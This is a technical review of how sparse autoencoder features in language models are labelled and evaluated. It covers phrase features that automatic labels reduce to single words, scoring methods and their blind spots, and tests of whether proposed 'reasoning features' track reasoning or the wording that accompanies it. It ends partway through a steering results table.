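Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, describe RouteSAE, an SAE that covers several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with one dictionary. For each token, a small network called a router chooses a layer from the middle half of the model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, labelled feature 19 "enumeration or distribution". A label such as "enumeration" is easy to apply too widely, but according to GPT-4o's explanation, this feature consistently fires on words such as "each", "neither", "all" and "both".

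The three printed passages don't fit this label. The highlighted words are "next" in "moved on to the next topic", "on" in "it's time to move on to the smaller components", and "onto" in "we can move onto creating a tool". Their activations range from 16.4 to 17.7. All three passages are about moving from one subject or task to another, and none of the highlighted words is in GPT-4o's list. The first passage contains "both", but much earlier than the highlighted word.

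Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to two passages for each token on which a feature fired, so it may have received others that fit the label better. The instructions might also have influenced its answer, because they gave "enumeration" as an example of a high-level feature. "Moving on to the next thing" describes the printed passages better. Lists without such a phrase, like "salt, butter and flour", would test the original label.

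The printed passages for two other RouteSAE features fit their labels better, though not perfectly. GPT-4o described feature 1424 as firing on the day of the month in dates and found no exceptions. All three passages contain a date, but in "1 January 2007" the highlighted word is the month. Feature 2271 is described as detecting comparisons and equality. One of its passages contains "just-as-conservative-as", and the others contain "Equally important" and "equal amount". These fit the general topic, but it is hard to tell whether the feature requires a construction such as "as… as" or mainly responds to words like "equal".

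A feature's firing rate can also show that its label is too narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) gives an automatic description of an English-specific feature in layer 15 of Llama-3.2-1B. The description covers dates, conjunctions, punctuation and other elements that "organize, enumerate, or specify information in lists". But the researchers selected features that were active on more than 10% of the tokens in a language. A feature that is active this often in ordinary English can't be specific to lists, even if it is active in many of them.

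Feature 11 in the GPT-2 dictionary is a more promising candidate for a list detector. Dooms and Wilhelm describe it as requiring a sequence of punctuation or short first names, which suggests that it depends on earlier items of the same kind, but they give no example passages. Comparing the feature's activations on "Tom, Ann, Bob," and "Tom, who met Ann, told Bob," would show whether the names have to form a list, since both texts contain the same three names in the same order and end with "Bob" and a comma.

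### Fixed expressions and families of phrases

Some phrase features fire once the whole trigger phrase has appeared. Gao and colleagues mention one from earlier work that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", so its described trigger does not depend on later text. The two phrases could be examples of a broader pattern. Testing "won't stop" would show whether the feature responds to other negative verbs, "do not stop" whether it needs the contraction, and "don't start" whether it needs the word "stop".

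Shi and colleagues describe a RouteSAE feature for "more [X] than [Y]". The feature can respond to the full comparison only from "than" onwards, because at "more" the text could still continue "more cheese, please". Testing it on "less cheese than" would show whether it requires "more" or responds to comparisons in general.

Another of their features covers expressions about making every effort, including "do my best" and "do all he could". These share little wording beyond "do", so if the description is right, no single n-gram can explain the feature. "Do my best" and "do my taxes" have the same first two words, so the feature should distinguish them only at the last word.

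The researchers also increased this feature's activation to 20 while the model answered a question. The response sounded more determined and included "I can do this", which isn't one of the phrases in the description. This suggests that the feature's direction affects the tone of the output as well as its wording. However, this is only one printed example, and it doesn't show what activates the feature.

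## Why automatic explanations tend to name a single word

Language models wrote many of the labels in the previous section, because an SAE can have far too many features for people to label by hand. These automatic labels can leave out earlier words that must be present for a feature to activate. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was automatically labeled "belt". The model that writes the label may overlook the rest of the phrase, and the usual tests of a label often miss the mistake.

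### The explain-and-score pipeline

Researchers collect passages where a feature is active and mark the tokens where it activates. A second language model, the explainer, reads the marked passages and writes a short description. A scorer, usually another language model, then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new text.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, now called simulation scoring. GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activations from a description of the neuron, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported that simulation scoring took prompts of about 24,000 tokens to score five examples, and proposed two tests that needed fewer than 800.

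In the first test, detection, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. For each feature, the test uses 50 passages that activate it, spread evenly from weak to strong activation, and 20 random passages that do not. In the second test, fuzzing, all 70 passages activate the feature, but 20 have the wrong tokens marked, and the scorer has to find the correctly marked ones. The score for both tests is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative ones.

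### What the explainer receives

EleutherAI's method puts double angle brackets around the tokens with the highest activations. The examples in its post have brackets around whole idioms, such as "over the moon", as they would if a feature fired on every word of the phrase. But a "need to" feature fires on "to", so only "to" gets brackets, and "need" looks like any other unmarked word. A real idiom feature would probably fire only on "moon", since "and he was over" could continue in many ways until "moon" completes the idiom.

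Puri and colleagues compared brackets with a list of words and their activations. The list gave slightly better descriptions, but like the brackets, it doesn't distinguish "need" from the irrelevant words in the passage, because they all have an activation of zero.

The passages do contain some evidence about the trigger. If "need" comes before "to" in all of them, an explainer can detect the repetition, and automatic labels do sometimes name a phrase. For example, a feature in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has the label "Get it right" on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. A passage such as "I need to drive to Leeds" is even more useful because only the first "to" is marked, but the explainer has to compare the two with no instruction that the difference matters. Most passages contain no such pair, and the explainer usually receives no passages in which the feature stays inactive.

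### A scoring example

Suppose a feature fires on "to" only directly after "need", but the explainer describes it as "the word 'to'". The test text has 100,000 tokens. As in the earlier invented example, 2,000 of them are "to", and 50 of those come directly after "need", so the feature is active at 50 positions and inactive at 99,950. A scorer that follows the description exactly will predict activation at all 2,000 occurrences of "to".

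Recall is the share of active positions that the scorer finds. Here it finds all 50, so recall is 100%. Precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and this depends on which inactive positions are in the test.

| Inactive positions in the test | How many are "to" | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 chosen at random | About 1 | 98% | 99% |
| 25 with "to" and 25 without | 25 | 67% | 75% |
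| 50 with "to" after other words | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| All 99,950 | 1,950 | 2.5% | 99% |

The correct description, "'to' directly after 'need'", would get 100% in every row. With random negatives, the wrong description's balanced accuracy is only one point lower. When every negative contains "to", it is 50 points lower, which is no better than guessing.

The last row shows that a larger random sample doesn't solve the problem. Although 97.5% of the places the description picks out are false positives, balanced accuracy is still 99% because 98,000 of the negatives contain no "to" and are easy to rule out.

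Fuzzing has the same weakness. If the incorrect marks fall on random tokens, about 2% of them will land on another "to", so a scorer using the wrong description can still reject nearly all of them. EleutherAI found that its scorer was very poor at recognising incorrectly marked passages, so in practice the scores are noisier than this.

Detection works differently because it uses whole passages. If "to" makes up 2% of tokens and occurs independently at each position, about 73% of random 64-token passages contain it. A scorer given the description "the word 'to'" would then wrongly accept most of the negatives, and its balanced accuracy would be about 64%. But if "belt" makes up one token in 20,000, only 0.3% of random passages contain it, so the label "belt" would get a nearly perfect score for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt". Detection with random negatives can therefore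 expose a missing phrase when the firing word is very common, but rarely when the word is unusual.

EleutherAI called random counterexamples a weak signal for precision. It gave the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "stop" has low precision because it also covers other contexts, while "stop after 'don't'" has low recall because it misses "won't". Simulation scoring also favours the broader description, because a scorer that predicts activation on every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

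EleutherAI found that giving the explainer extra information did not significantly improve scores. In one version, it prompted the explainer to list interesting tokens from the context as well as the activating ones. EleutherAI thought the explainers were overthinking and producing vague descriptions, which may be true. But the scoring could also hide an improvement. If "the word 'to'" already scores 99%, a prompt that helps the explainer identify "need" can add at most one percentage point.

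High scores are also weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that models with random weights can produce features whose explanations score about as well as those from trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports automatic interpretability scores of 0.90 for trained SAEs and 0.87 for random baselines.

### How often labels fail

One way to catch an overly broad label is to have a language model write sentences that fit it and check whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI did this for 300 features of a GPT-2 SAE, with ten sentences per feature, and for a significant fraction of the labels, the sentences did not activate the feature. EleutherAI suggested that some of these labels left out necessary context, though the failures might also have come from the model that wrote the sentences.

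The LessWrong forum post *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports a manual check of explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for labelling features. Of the first 50 features in a Gemma-2 SAE, 38% had an explanation that failed in some identifiable way. These failures included explanations that were too broad, too narrow, false, unreadable, or about the input when the feature mainly affected the output, so the share that missed a phrase must be lower than 38%.

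### Separate scores for separate errors

Puri and colleagues split the evaluation of a label into four scores:

- **Clarity** compares the feature's activation on sentences written from the label with its activation on random natural text.
- **Responsiveness** uses only natural text, including passages with high and low activation. A language model rates whether each passage expresses the label, and the score measures whether activation is higher on those that do.
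- **Purity** uses the same ratings to measure whether passages that don't express the label also activate the feature strongly.
- **Faithfulness** measures whether steering with the feature makes the model produce more text that fits the label.

Clarity and Responsiveness are both calculated as

$$G = \left|\,2P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

$a_c$ is the activation on a randomly chosen text that expresses the label, and $a_n$ is the activation on one that doesn't. An SAE feature is often zero on both, so it makes sense to count a tie as half. A score of 1 then means activation completely separates the two groups of texts, and 0 means neither group tends to have higher activation.

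In the "belt" example, Responsiveness and Purity were high but Clarity was low. We would expect this if natural passages containing "belt" are rare and the strongly activating ones all contain the full expression. But a language model asked to write about belts will probably write about clothing or car seats, and the feature will stay inactive.

The same thing would happen to the label "the word 'to'". Suppose that "need to" appears in 5% of the sentences written from this label and 1% of the random passages, and that the feature is equally active wherever the phrase appears. Clarity would be only 0.04. But this score depends on how often the model writing the sentences happens to use "need to". If it used the phrase in 80% of them, Clarity would be 0.79 and the label would look fairly good.

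For each comparison, Puri and colleagues used these scores to rate descriptions of 1,000 randomly chosen features or neurons from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the average scores for descriptions from their own pipeline and from Neuronpedia.

| Described units | Source of descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
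| SAE with about 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with about 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SAE with about 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE with about 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The smaller SAE had higher Responsiveness and Purity than the neurons but lower Clarity. The researchers traced the lower Clarity to a cluster of SAE features that scored low on Clarity and moderate to high on the other two measures, the same pattern as in the "belt" example. They concluded that the labels for these features were close to the right concept but not precise enough to produce text that activates the features.

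Clarity also fell more than the other scores when the SAE had four times as many features. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes an exact description harder to write. This fits the earlier finding that features split in larger SAEs. Labels that omit earlier words may not explain most of the decline, because labels can also be imprecise about topic or meaning.

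Changing the explainer or its input raised Clarity for SAE features only modestly. The score rose from 0.56 to 0.60 with 50 passages instead of five, from 0.57 to 0.59 with listed activations instead of brackets, and from 0.58 to 0.61 with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini. The gains may be small because these changes give the explainer more positive examples, or help it read them better, but still don't give it examples where the same word appears and the feature doesn't activate.

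### Harder negatives and more detailed descriptions

The scoring example suggests choosing negatives that resemble the positives. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) try to falsify a description using inactive sentences that are similar to the positives. They report that these negatives expose biases in existing methods, which tend to produce overly broad descriptions.

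How well this works for phrases depends on what counts as similar. "Renters must move out" is close in meaning to "The tenants need to leave" but doesn't contain "to", so it can't show that the label "the word 'to'" is too broad. "The tenants went to Leeds" can, because it contains "to", even though it is about something else. A test for phrase features therefore needs negatives that contain the firing word, whether or not they share the topic.

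EleutherAI tried taking negative examples from features with similar decoder directions. The features nearest to a "need to" feature might be those for "want to" and "have to", whose examples would be the right kind of negative. The method didn't fully account for similar features being active together, so EleutherAI treated the results as preliminary. A language model can also write counterexamples, as Ma and colleagues had one do for the reasoning features described earlier.

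Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also replaced the usual single-sentence label with a structured description made of components. Their explainer revises its descriptions repeatedly and explores alternatives in a tree. They report that both changes improve explanation quality. A description in parts suits a feature with several triggers because it could, for example, list "to" after "need" and "that" after "shown" separately, where a single sentence might reduce both to "common function words".

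Researchers can run a simpler check before generating any description. EleutherAI looked for features that fire on only a few different tokens, then put each of those tokens after 19 random ones. If a feature usually still fires, the token alone is enough to activate it, and a one-word label is reasonable. In GPT-2, a substantial share of early-layer features passed.

EleutherAI also searched a sample of 1,000 features for those that fire after at most 20 different preceding tokens, and found only a handful. The search would miss a feature for infinitives that fires after "need", "hopes", "unable" and dozens of other words, so the result doesn't show that phrase features are rare.

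### Co-occurrence graphs

Another approach replaces the list of top tokens with a representation that includes their neighbours. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues build a graph for each feature from the windows of text around its strong activations. The nodes are the 30 most frequent tokens in these windows, and an edge connects two tokens that occur together at least three times. The graph for a "need to" feature would connect "need" and "to", even though the feature fires only on "to".

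However, the graph loses much of what matters about the phrase. The edges have no direction, so "need to" and "to need" give the same connection. The windows also include words after the firing position, which can't be part of the trigger. The method compares graphs by how often tokens occur together and ignores which tokens they are, so two features with similar counts could look alike even if their phrases had nothing in common.

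The researchers applied the method to 2,048 features from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using about 79,000 tokens of artificial text, and grouped the features into ten clusters. They then measured purity, the share of features that have the most common label in their cluster. Purity was 0.760 for clusters based on the graphs and 0.754 for clusters based on decoder directions. It was higher, at 0.854, for clusters based on simple counts of each feature's top tokens.

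Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to token counts. This benefit is unproven for phrases, because the labels only recorded whether a feature's tokens were mostly letters, digits, symbols or a mixture. "To" and "need to" both count as letters, so a method that separated them perfectly would score no higher for it. Token counts also had an advantage, because the labels came from each feature's top tokens.

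### Probing features with short templates

The methods described so far mostly rely on text that researchers have already collected. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a language model that can run its own tests and revise its explanation based on the results. One of its tools puts every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The [token]", and records the feature's activation for each one. If the template contains only the token, this is the unigram scan described earlier. The agent can then add words before the token and repeat the scan.

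The clearest example is feature 3450 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Text before the tested token | Tokens tested | Tokens that activated the feature | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 255,994 | 0 | 0 |
| "Despite" | 50,000 chosen at random | 4 | 7.75 |
| "Despite" | 255,994 | 39 | 9.75 |

The words that activated the feature after "Despite" included "soundness", "flawless", "manageable" and "reassurance". Someone who looked only at these firing tokens might label the feature "positive qualities", but none of the words activated it alone. This is good evidence that the feature needs something before the firing position. The table doesn't show that it needs "Despite" specifically, because adding any word also moves the tested token one place further from the start. A scan after "Because of" or "Yesterday" would help settle this.

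A scan can also correct a label taken from ordinary text. For feature 1830 in the same layer, the word "the" dominated the 45 passages available on Neuronpedia. The scan found 22 single tokens that activated the feature, including "InThe", "inthe" and the Italian words "nei" and "nella", which all mean "in the". None of the 22 appeared in the Neuronpedia passages. The feature probably responds to "in the", which is usually two tokens in English and one in Italian. Comparing the feature's activation on "in the" and "near the" would test this.

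The agent instead settled on Italian words such as "nel" and "nella" as its most specific description, and this description received a perfect score. The input score combines activation coverage $A$ with boundary rejection $B$:

$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

Coverage is the percentage of texts written to fit the description in which the feature activates, and rejection is the percentage of boundary texts, which fall just outside the description, in which it doesn't. The label "the word 'to'" would have low coverage, because most sentences with "to" don't contain "need to". A label that is too narrow can have perfect coverage, so only rejection can reveal the problem. The description of feature 1830 leaves out the English word that dominated the feature's natural examples, yet rejection was 100%. The boundary texts apparently contained no English phrase that activated the feature strongly enough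 to count.

Across 100 features, explanations that began with Neuronpedia passages scored an average of 82.1% before revision and 91.4% after it. Explanations that began with the empty template improved from an average of 72.7% to 88.5%. Their initial coverage was also lower, at 68.2% compared with 83.8%. This may be partly because some features need an earlier word, and the empty template can't show what activates them.

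The agent ran further scans for only five of the 100 features, all in layer 18. It also has to guess which earlier word to try, because a full scan covers about 256,000 tokens and there are about 66 billion possible pairs of tokens, too many to test. A passage from ordinary text can suggest a word such as "Despite", and a template can then test whether the feature depends on that word.

Labelling a whole dictionary would also take less computation if one started from ordinary text and used templates only for features whose labels name a single word. For one feature, Liu and colleagues estimate that template scans process an average of about 595,000 token positions, 87% fewer than the 4.7 million in Neuronpedia's body of text. But for all 100 features, the scans processed 8.8 million, because the agent ran its follow-up scans separately for each feature, while one pass through ordinary text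 covers every feature.

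## Testing whether a feature tracks reasoning or the wording that goes with it

While the label "belt" leaves out part of what its feature responds to, labels such as "reflection" and "uncertainty" can overstate what a feature does. Models that reason step by step write "wait", "alternatively" and "First, I need to" much more often than ordinary text does. A feature that responds to one of these phrases will therefore be more active on reasoning texts, even if it plays no part in the reasoning.

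### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reproduce the long written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They listed the words that appeared far more often in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to maths problems than in reference solutions to the same problems. After removing words common in books, they chose ten that seemed to express reasoning, like "wait" and "alternatively".

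They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 and gave each feature a "ReasonScore":

$$R_i = s_i^{\text{near}}\,H_i^{0.7} - s_i^{\text{far}}$$

The "near" region covers each of the ten words, the two tokens before it and the three after it, and the "far" region covers every other token. Each $s_i$ is the feature's mean activation in one region, divided by the sum of all features' mean activations in that region. $H_i$ is the normalised entropy of the feature's activation across the ten words.

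A feature that is equally active around two of the words has an $H_i$ of 0.30, which reduces the first term to 43% of its value. A detector for "wait" alone has an $H_i$ of 0, so it can't score above zero. The score therefore favours features that are active around several of the words, but it can't distinguish a feature for reconsidering an answer from one for hedging vocabulary in general.

Galichin and colleagues read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with each feature by adding its direction, scaled to twice its maximum activation. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, nine of the 46 features improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference, and eight reduced it by up to four points. The researchers tested the best nine on two more benchmarks, along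 with feature 3942, which shortened the model's answers. The table shows some of the results, which use a majority vote over four answers to each question.

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | Average tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 25953 (exploration) | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12,800 |
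| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

The gains on MATH-500 are probably overstated, because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the features. The other two benchmarks don't have this flaw, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the largest gain is just four more correct answers, from 16 to 20. Longer reasoning can't explain that gain, because the reasoning became slightly shorter. Steering with random features at the same strength would show how much scores change by chance.

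The researchers also tested whether the features exist before a model learns to reason. They trained an SAE on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B with general text, then continued its training with the reasoning model, with reasoning texts, or with both. They counted one of the 46 features as present if the resulting SAE had one with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). None of the 46 was present with the ordinary model and general text, or after switching only the model. Switching only the texts gave 4%. With both the reasoning model and reasoning texts, 51% or 60% were present, depending on whether the model or the texts were switched first.

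This is decent evidence that the features do more than detect "wait", because a simple detector should also appear when the ordinary model reads texts full of the word. But a model that learns to write "wait" also has to learn where the word belongs, and it could develop new features for predicting it, which would still be features for wording.

*How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) combines SAEs with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. It concludes that step-by-step reasoning on maths problems gives sparser features with stronger causal effects, but only in sufficiently large models. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) studies two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It is less direct evidence about SAE features, because a steering vector doesn't have to come from an SAE. According to Ma and colleagues,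 work of this kind has found that steering makes reasoning longer and models more confident.

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) criticises the keyword method, arguing that many features that activate strongly on words such as "wait" correlate only superficially with reasoning and can't control the model's reasoning strategy. The alternative, as Ma and colleagues describe it, is to select features that make reasoning words more likely in the output. This measures a feature's effect instead of its activation, but it still identifies reasoning by vocabulary.

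### Choosing features to test

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be reliably active on reasoning text and much less active on other text. It must not respond to other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning. It must also stay active when a paraphrase changes the style of the reasoning but keeps the logic.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 passages of general text, each with at most 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

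$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{R} - \bar a_i^{N}}{s_i}$$

Here $\bar a_i^{R}$ and $\bar a_i^{N}$ are the feature's averages on the reasoning and non-reasoning texts, and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the two groups combined. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset (the maths problems or the general questions), they kept the 100 features with the highest $d$, provided that each passed minimum thresholds for effect size and statistical significance.

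Even before any test of wording, the candidates were not very good at identifying reasoning. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, the researchers also ranked features by how often a random reasoning text activates them more than a random general text. The top 100 averaged 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, so on average they barely met the first condition.

The choice of candidates also depended heavily on the dataset. Across six combinations of Gemma-3 model and layer, between 11 and 32 of the top 100 features for maths were also in the top 100 for general questions. Two random sets of 100 from a dictionary of 16,384 would share fewer than one feature on average, so the overlap isn't due to chance. But a feature that tracks reasoning in general should usually appear in both lists, and most of the features appeared in only one. This evidence doesn't depend on the later tests or on a language model's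 judgement.

Planning phrases may be overrepresented in the reasoning texts because the texts are short. Ma and colleagues report in an appendix that they truncated them to 64 tokens, or about 50 words. If they kept the beginning of each text, many samples would contain a restatement of the question and a plan, but little of the reasoning that followed.

### Inserting a feature's favourite words

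Ma and colleagues next tested each candidate feature with token injection. They ranked tokens by the feature's mean activation on them in the reasoning texts, then inserted some of the top tokens into general text. They compared the feature's highest activation in 500 altered texts with its highest activation in 500 unaltered ones.

They tried eight strategies. Four used three of the feature's top ten tokens, placed at the start, scattered through the text, substituted for random words or added as a list with commas. Two more inserted either two bigrams or one trigram that strongly activated the feature. The others inserted tokens along with words that often came before them. The strategy with the largest effect determined the feature's class:

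| Class | Largest effect of injection |
|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of at least 0.8 |
| Partially token-driven | $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Weakly token-driven | $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Context-dependent | $d$ below 0.2 |

The rules also require statistical significance, but with 500 texts in each group, any effect of 0.2 or more meets this requirement, so in practice the size of the effect determines the class.

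The next table gives the results for all ten combinations of model and layer. Each cell shows the figure for maths first, then the one for general questions. The last column combines the three token-driven classes.

| Model and layer | Average $d$, reasoning against general text | Average $d$, injected against unaltered text | Features raised by injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 17 | 0.78, 0.95 | 1.27, 0.98 | 79%, 83% |
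| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 0.84, 0.92 | 0.54, 0.66 | 45%, 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B, 27 | 0.81, 1.00 | 1.04, 0.70 | 75%, 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 17 | 0.91, 0.98 | 1.40, 1.08 | 90%, 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 22 | 0.89, 1.04 | 1.41, 0.91 | 90%, 78% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27 | 0.89, 1.01 | 1.47, 0.76 | 89%, 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | 0.68, 0.78 | 0.90, 0.52 | 77%, 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 0.85, 1.02 | 0.91, 0.61 | 83%, 67% |
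| Gemma-2-9B, 21 | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.29, 0.29 | 46%, 43% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 13 | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.28, 0.21 | 56%, 43% |

The abstract reports that injection raised 45–90% of features. This range matches the 14 results in the main text, but both Gemma-2 models fall below it on general questions, at 43%. Two alternative rankings of the features in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B give results above it, at 95% and 96%.

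How much the words explain depends on the model. In Gemma-3-4B on maths, inserting a few words raised activation more than reasoning texts did, which strongly suggests that the words account for most of what made these features stand out. In the Gemma-2 models, inserting words had less than half the effect of the reasoning texts, and at most 8% of the features were in the strongest class. Words alone explain much less in these models, although every model had many features that responded to them.

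The DeepSeek model in the table and its SAE are the ones that Galichin and colleagues studied. However, Ma and colleagues chose features by Cohen's $d$ instead of ReasonScore, and they don't report how many of the 46 features they included. Their results cast doubt on the general method of selecting features by contrast, but they don't directly test those 46.

### What the injection classes mean

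A feature can be classed as "token-driven" even if no single token is enough to activate it. If inserting "need to" activates a feature but inserting "need" and "to" separately doesn't, the strongest strategy puts it in a token-driven class, though it is sequence-sensitive in this report's terminology. Random variation is a smaller concern, because even with eight attempts, less than 1% of features that don't respond to injection should reach 0.2 by chance.

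Placing tokens at the start of the text was the most effective strategy for 70% of the features in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on maths. Ma and colleagues conclude that the presence of the tokens is usually enough. But if presence alone mattered, scattering the same tokens through the text should work about as well. Tokens at the start can affect the activation at every later position, and three in a row might form a phrase. The test records only the highest activation in the text, so it doesn't show whether the feature fired on an inserted token or on something after it.

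Average activation can also overstate how well injection reproduces the effect of reasoning. In the same layer and dataset, the average was 417 on unaltered general text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues describe this as parity. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so injection closed only 36% of the median gap between general and reasoning text. A few features with very high activations probably dominate the average.

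The opposite label, "context-dependent", means only that injection had little effect. One reason could be that the text already contained the right word. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 whenever a word is present and 0 otherwise. If a fraction $p$ of unaltered texts contain the word, injecting it gives

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-p)}{p}}$$

For "to", which appears in about 73% of 64-token texts under the earlier assumptions, $d$ is 0.87. If "the" is 6% of tokens, 98% of texts contain it, and $d$ is just under 0.2. The feature for "the" would therefore count as context-dependent, even though its activation doesn't depend on context.

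A detector this simple would not have become a candidate, because it would be almost as active on general text as on reasoning text. But a feature that is only partly sensitive to context could pass both steps. Suppose any "the" gives an activation of about 8, and a planning sentence raises it to 10. With a standard deviation of 2, the feature separates reasoning from general text with a $d$ of 1. Adding more copies of "the" to general text might raise the average only from 8 to 8.2, for a $d$ of 0.1. The feature would still be context-dependent, even though "the" would account for 80% of its activation. This concern applies to real candidates, since two of the features described earlier in this class fire on "the" and "to".

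The test can also insert the wrong tokens, because ranking by mean activation can put rare words above "to" for a "need to" feature, as in the earlier example. The bigram strategies should catch many such features, but they insert only two of the feature's top 20 bigrams.

It would help to report the feature's activation at each inserted token and on the unaltered text. Readers could then distinguish a feature that was already at 80% of its usual level on reasoning text before injection from one that was near zero both before and after.

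### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues tested the context-dependent features further with Gemini 3 Pro. They examined 248 of the 364 features from the main experiments, taking up to 20 per combination of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, Gemini received the top tokens and some reasoning texts with the activation at every token, and proposed a description of what the feature detects.

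In each round, Gemini then wrote five candidates for each kind of counterexample. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if activation stayed below 5%.

The process stopped after three successes of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then used all the results to classify the feature as a reasoning feature or a confound, which responds to something that merely accompanies reasoning.

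It judged none of the 248 features genuine, with high confidence in 236 cases. It also found none among the 117 features it examined in the other three models, or among nine chosen with the alternative rankings. If the 248 were a random sample and every judgement were correct, it would be unlikely that more than about 1.2% of the context-dependent candidates were genuine.

The measured activations are the strongest part of this evidence, because Gemini wrote the texts but could not set how strongly the features responded to them. The 5% threshold is also strict, since a paraphrase succeeds only if it leaves the feature almost inactive. Three successes in as many as 50 attempts would be weak evidence, but most features needed far fewer attempts. In the appendix, 75% of features finished within two rounds, after at most ten texts of each kind, and three features reached the limit of ten rounds.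 These figures cover 153 features, while the main results cover 248.

The judgements depend more on Gemini, which proposed the description, wrote the texts meant to disprove it, and interpreted the results. The activations can't show whether a text lacks reasoning or whether a paraphrase keeps it. A second model or a human reader could decide this without seeing the activations. Readers can check some of Gemini's decisions using the published counterexamples for the 20 features discussed earlier.

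Several of the texts meant to contain no reasoning are hard to classify. In one, someone assembling a bookshelf works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for holes near the edge. The task is physical, but identifying the board this way is a simple inference. Recipes and packing instructions also state a goal and the steps towards it. They are good negative examples when testing for a mathematical deduction feature, but a planning feature should be active on them.

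The paraphrases may also remove some of the reasoning along with its wording. In one original text, the writer works out that a sticker problem calls for subtraction and uses the phrase "the operation I need to perform". The paraphrase keeps the calculation but removes the writer's statement of what to do. If the feature becomes inactive, it probably doesn't respond to the calculation itself, but it could respond to either the planning or its wording. In another original, the writer begins to consider the ethical concerns of AI, while the paraphrase only states where the risks are greatest. That paraphrase gives part of an answer instead of the process of reaching one, so it doesn't clearly preserve the reasoning.

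It is also unclear how often the procedure would reject a feature that tracks reasoning. Researchers could test this with a linear probe trained on varied texts to detect whether the next word requires an inference. If the probe worked on new wordings but Gemini still called it a confound, the procedure would be too strict. If the probe passed, the result of zero out of 248 would be more convincing.

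The counterexamples are good evidence that most of these features don't track inference in general, since many stay inactive during a worked calculation. They are weaker evidence that the features respond to wording rather than planning, because the two usually appear or disappear together in these texts.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They don't rule out features that respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning information spread across many features. The first possibility matters because injection removed 1,036 of the 1,400 candidates in the main experiments, and an effect of 0.2 was enough to remove a feature. Those removed could include a feature that responded mainly to reasoning but also slightly to "therefore".

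Ma and colleagues released their paper in January 2026. In May, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still described ReasonScore as direct evidence that sparse features can reveal a model's reasoning mechanisms. That could be true of some features despite the criticisms above, but high activation around reasoning words is not enough to establish it.

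### What steering can and can't settle

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. They used the three features most clearly associated with the maths texts and steered each at twice its maximum activation, as Galichin and colleagues had done.

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
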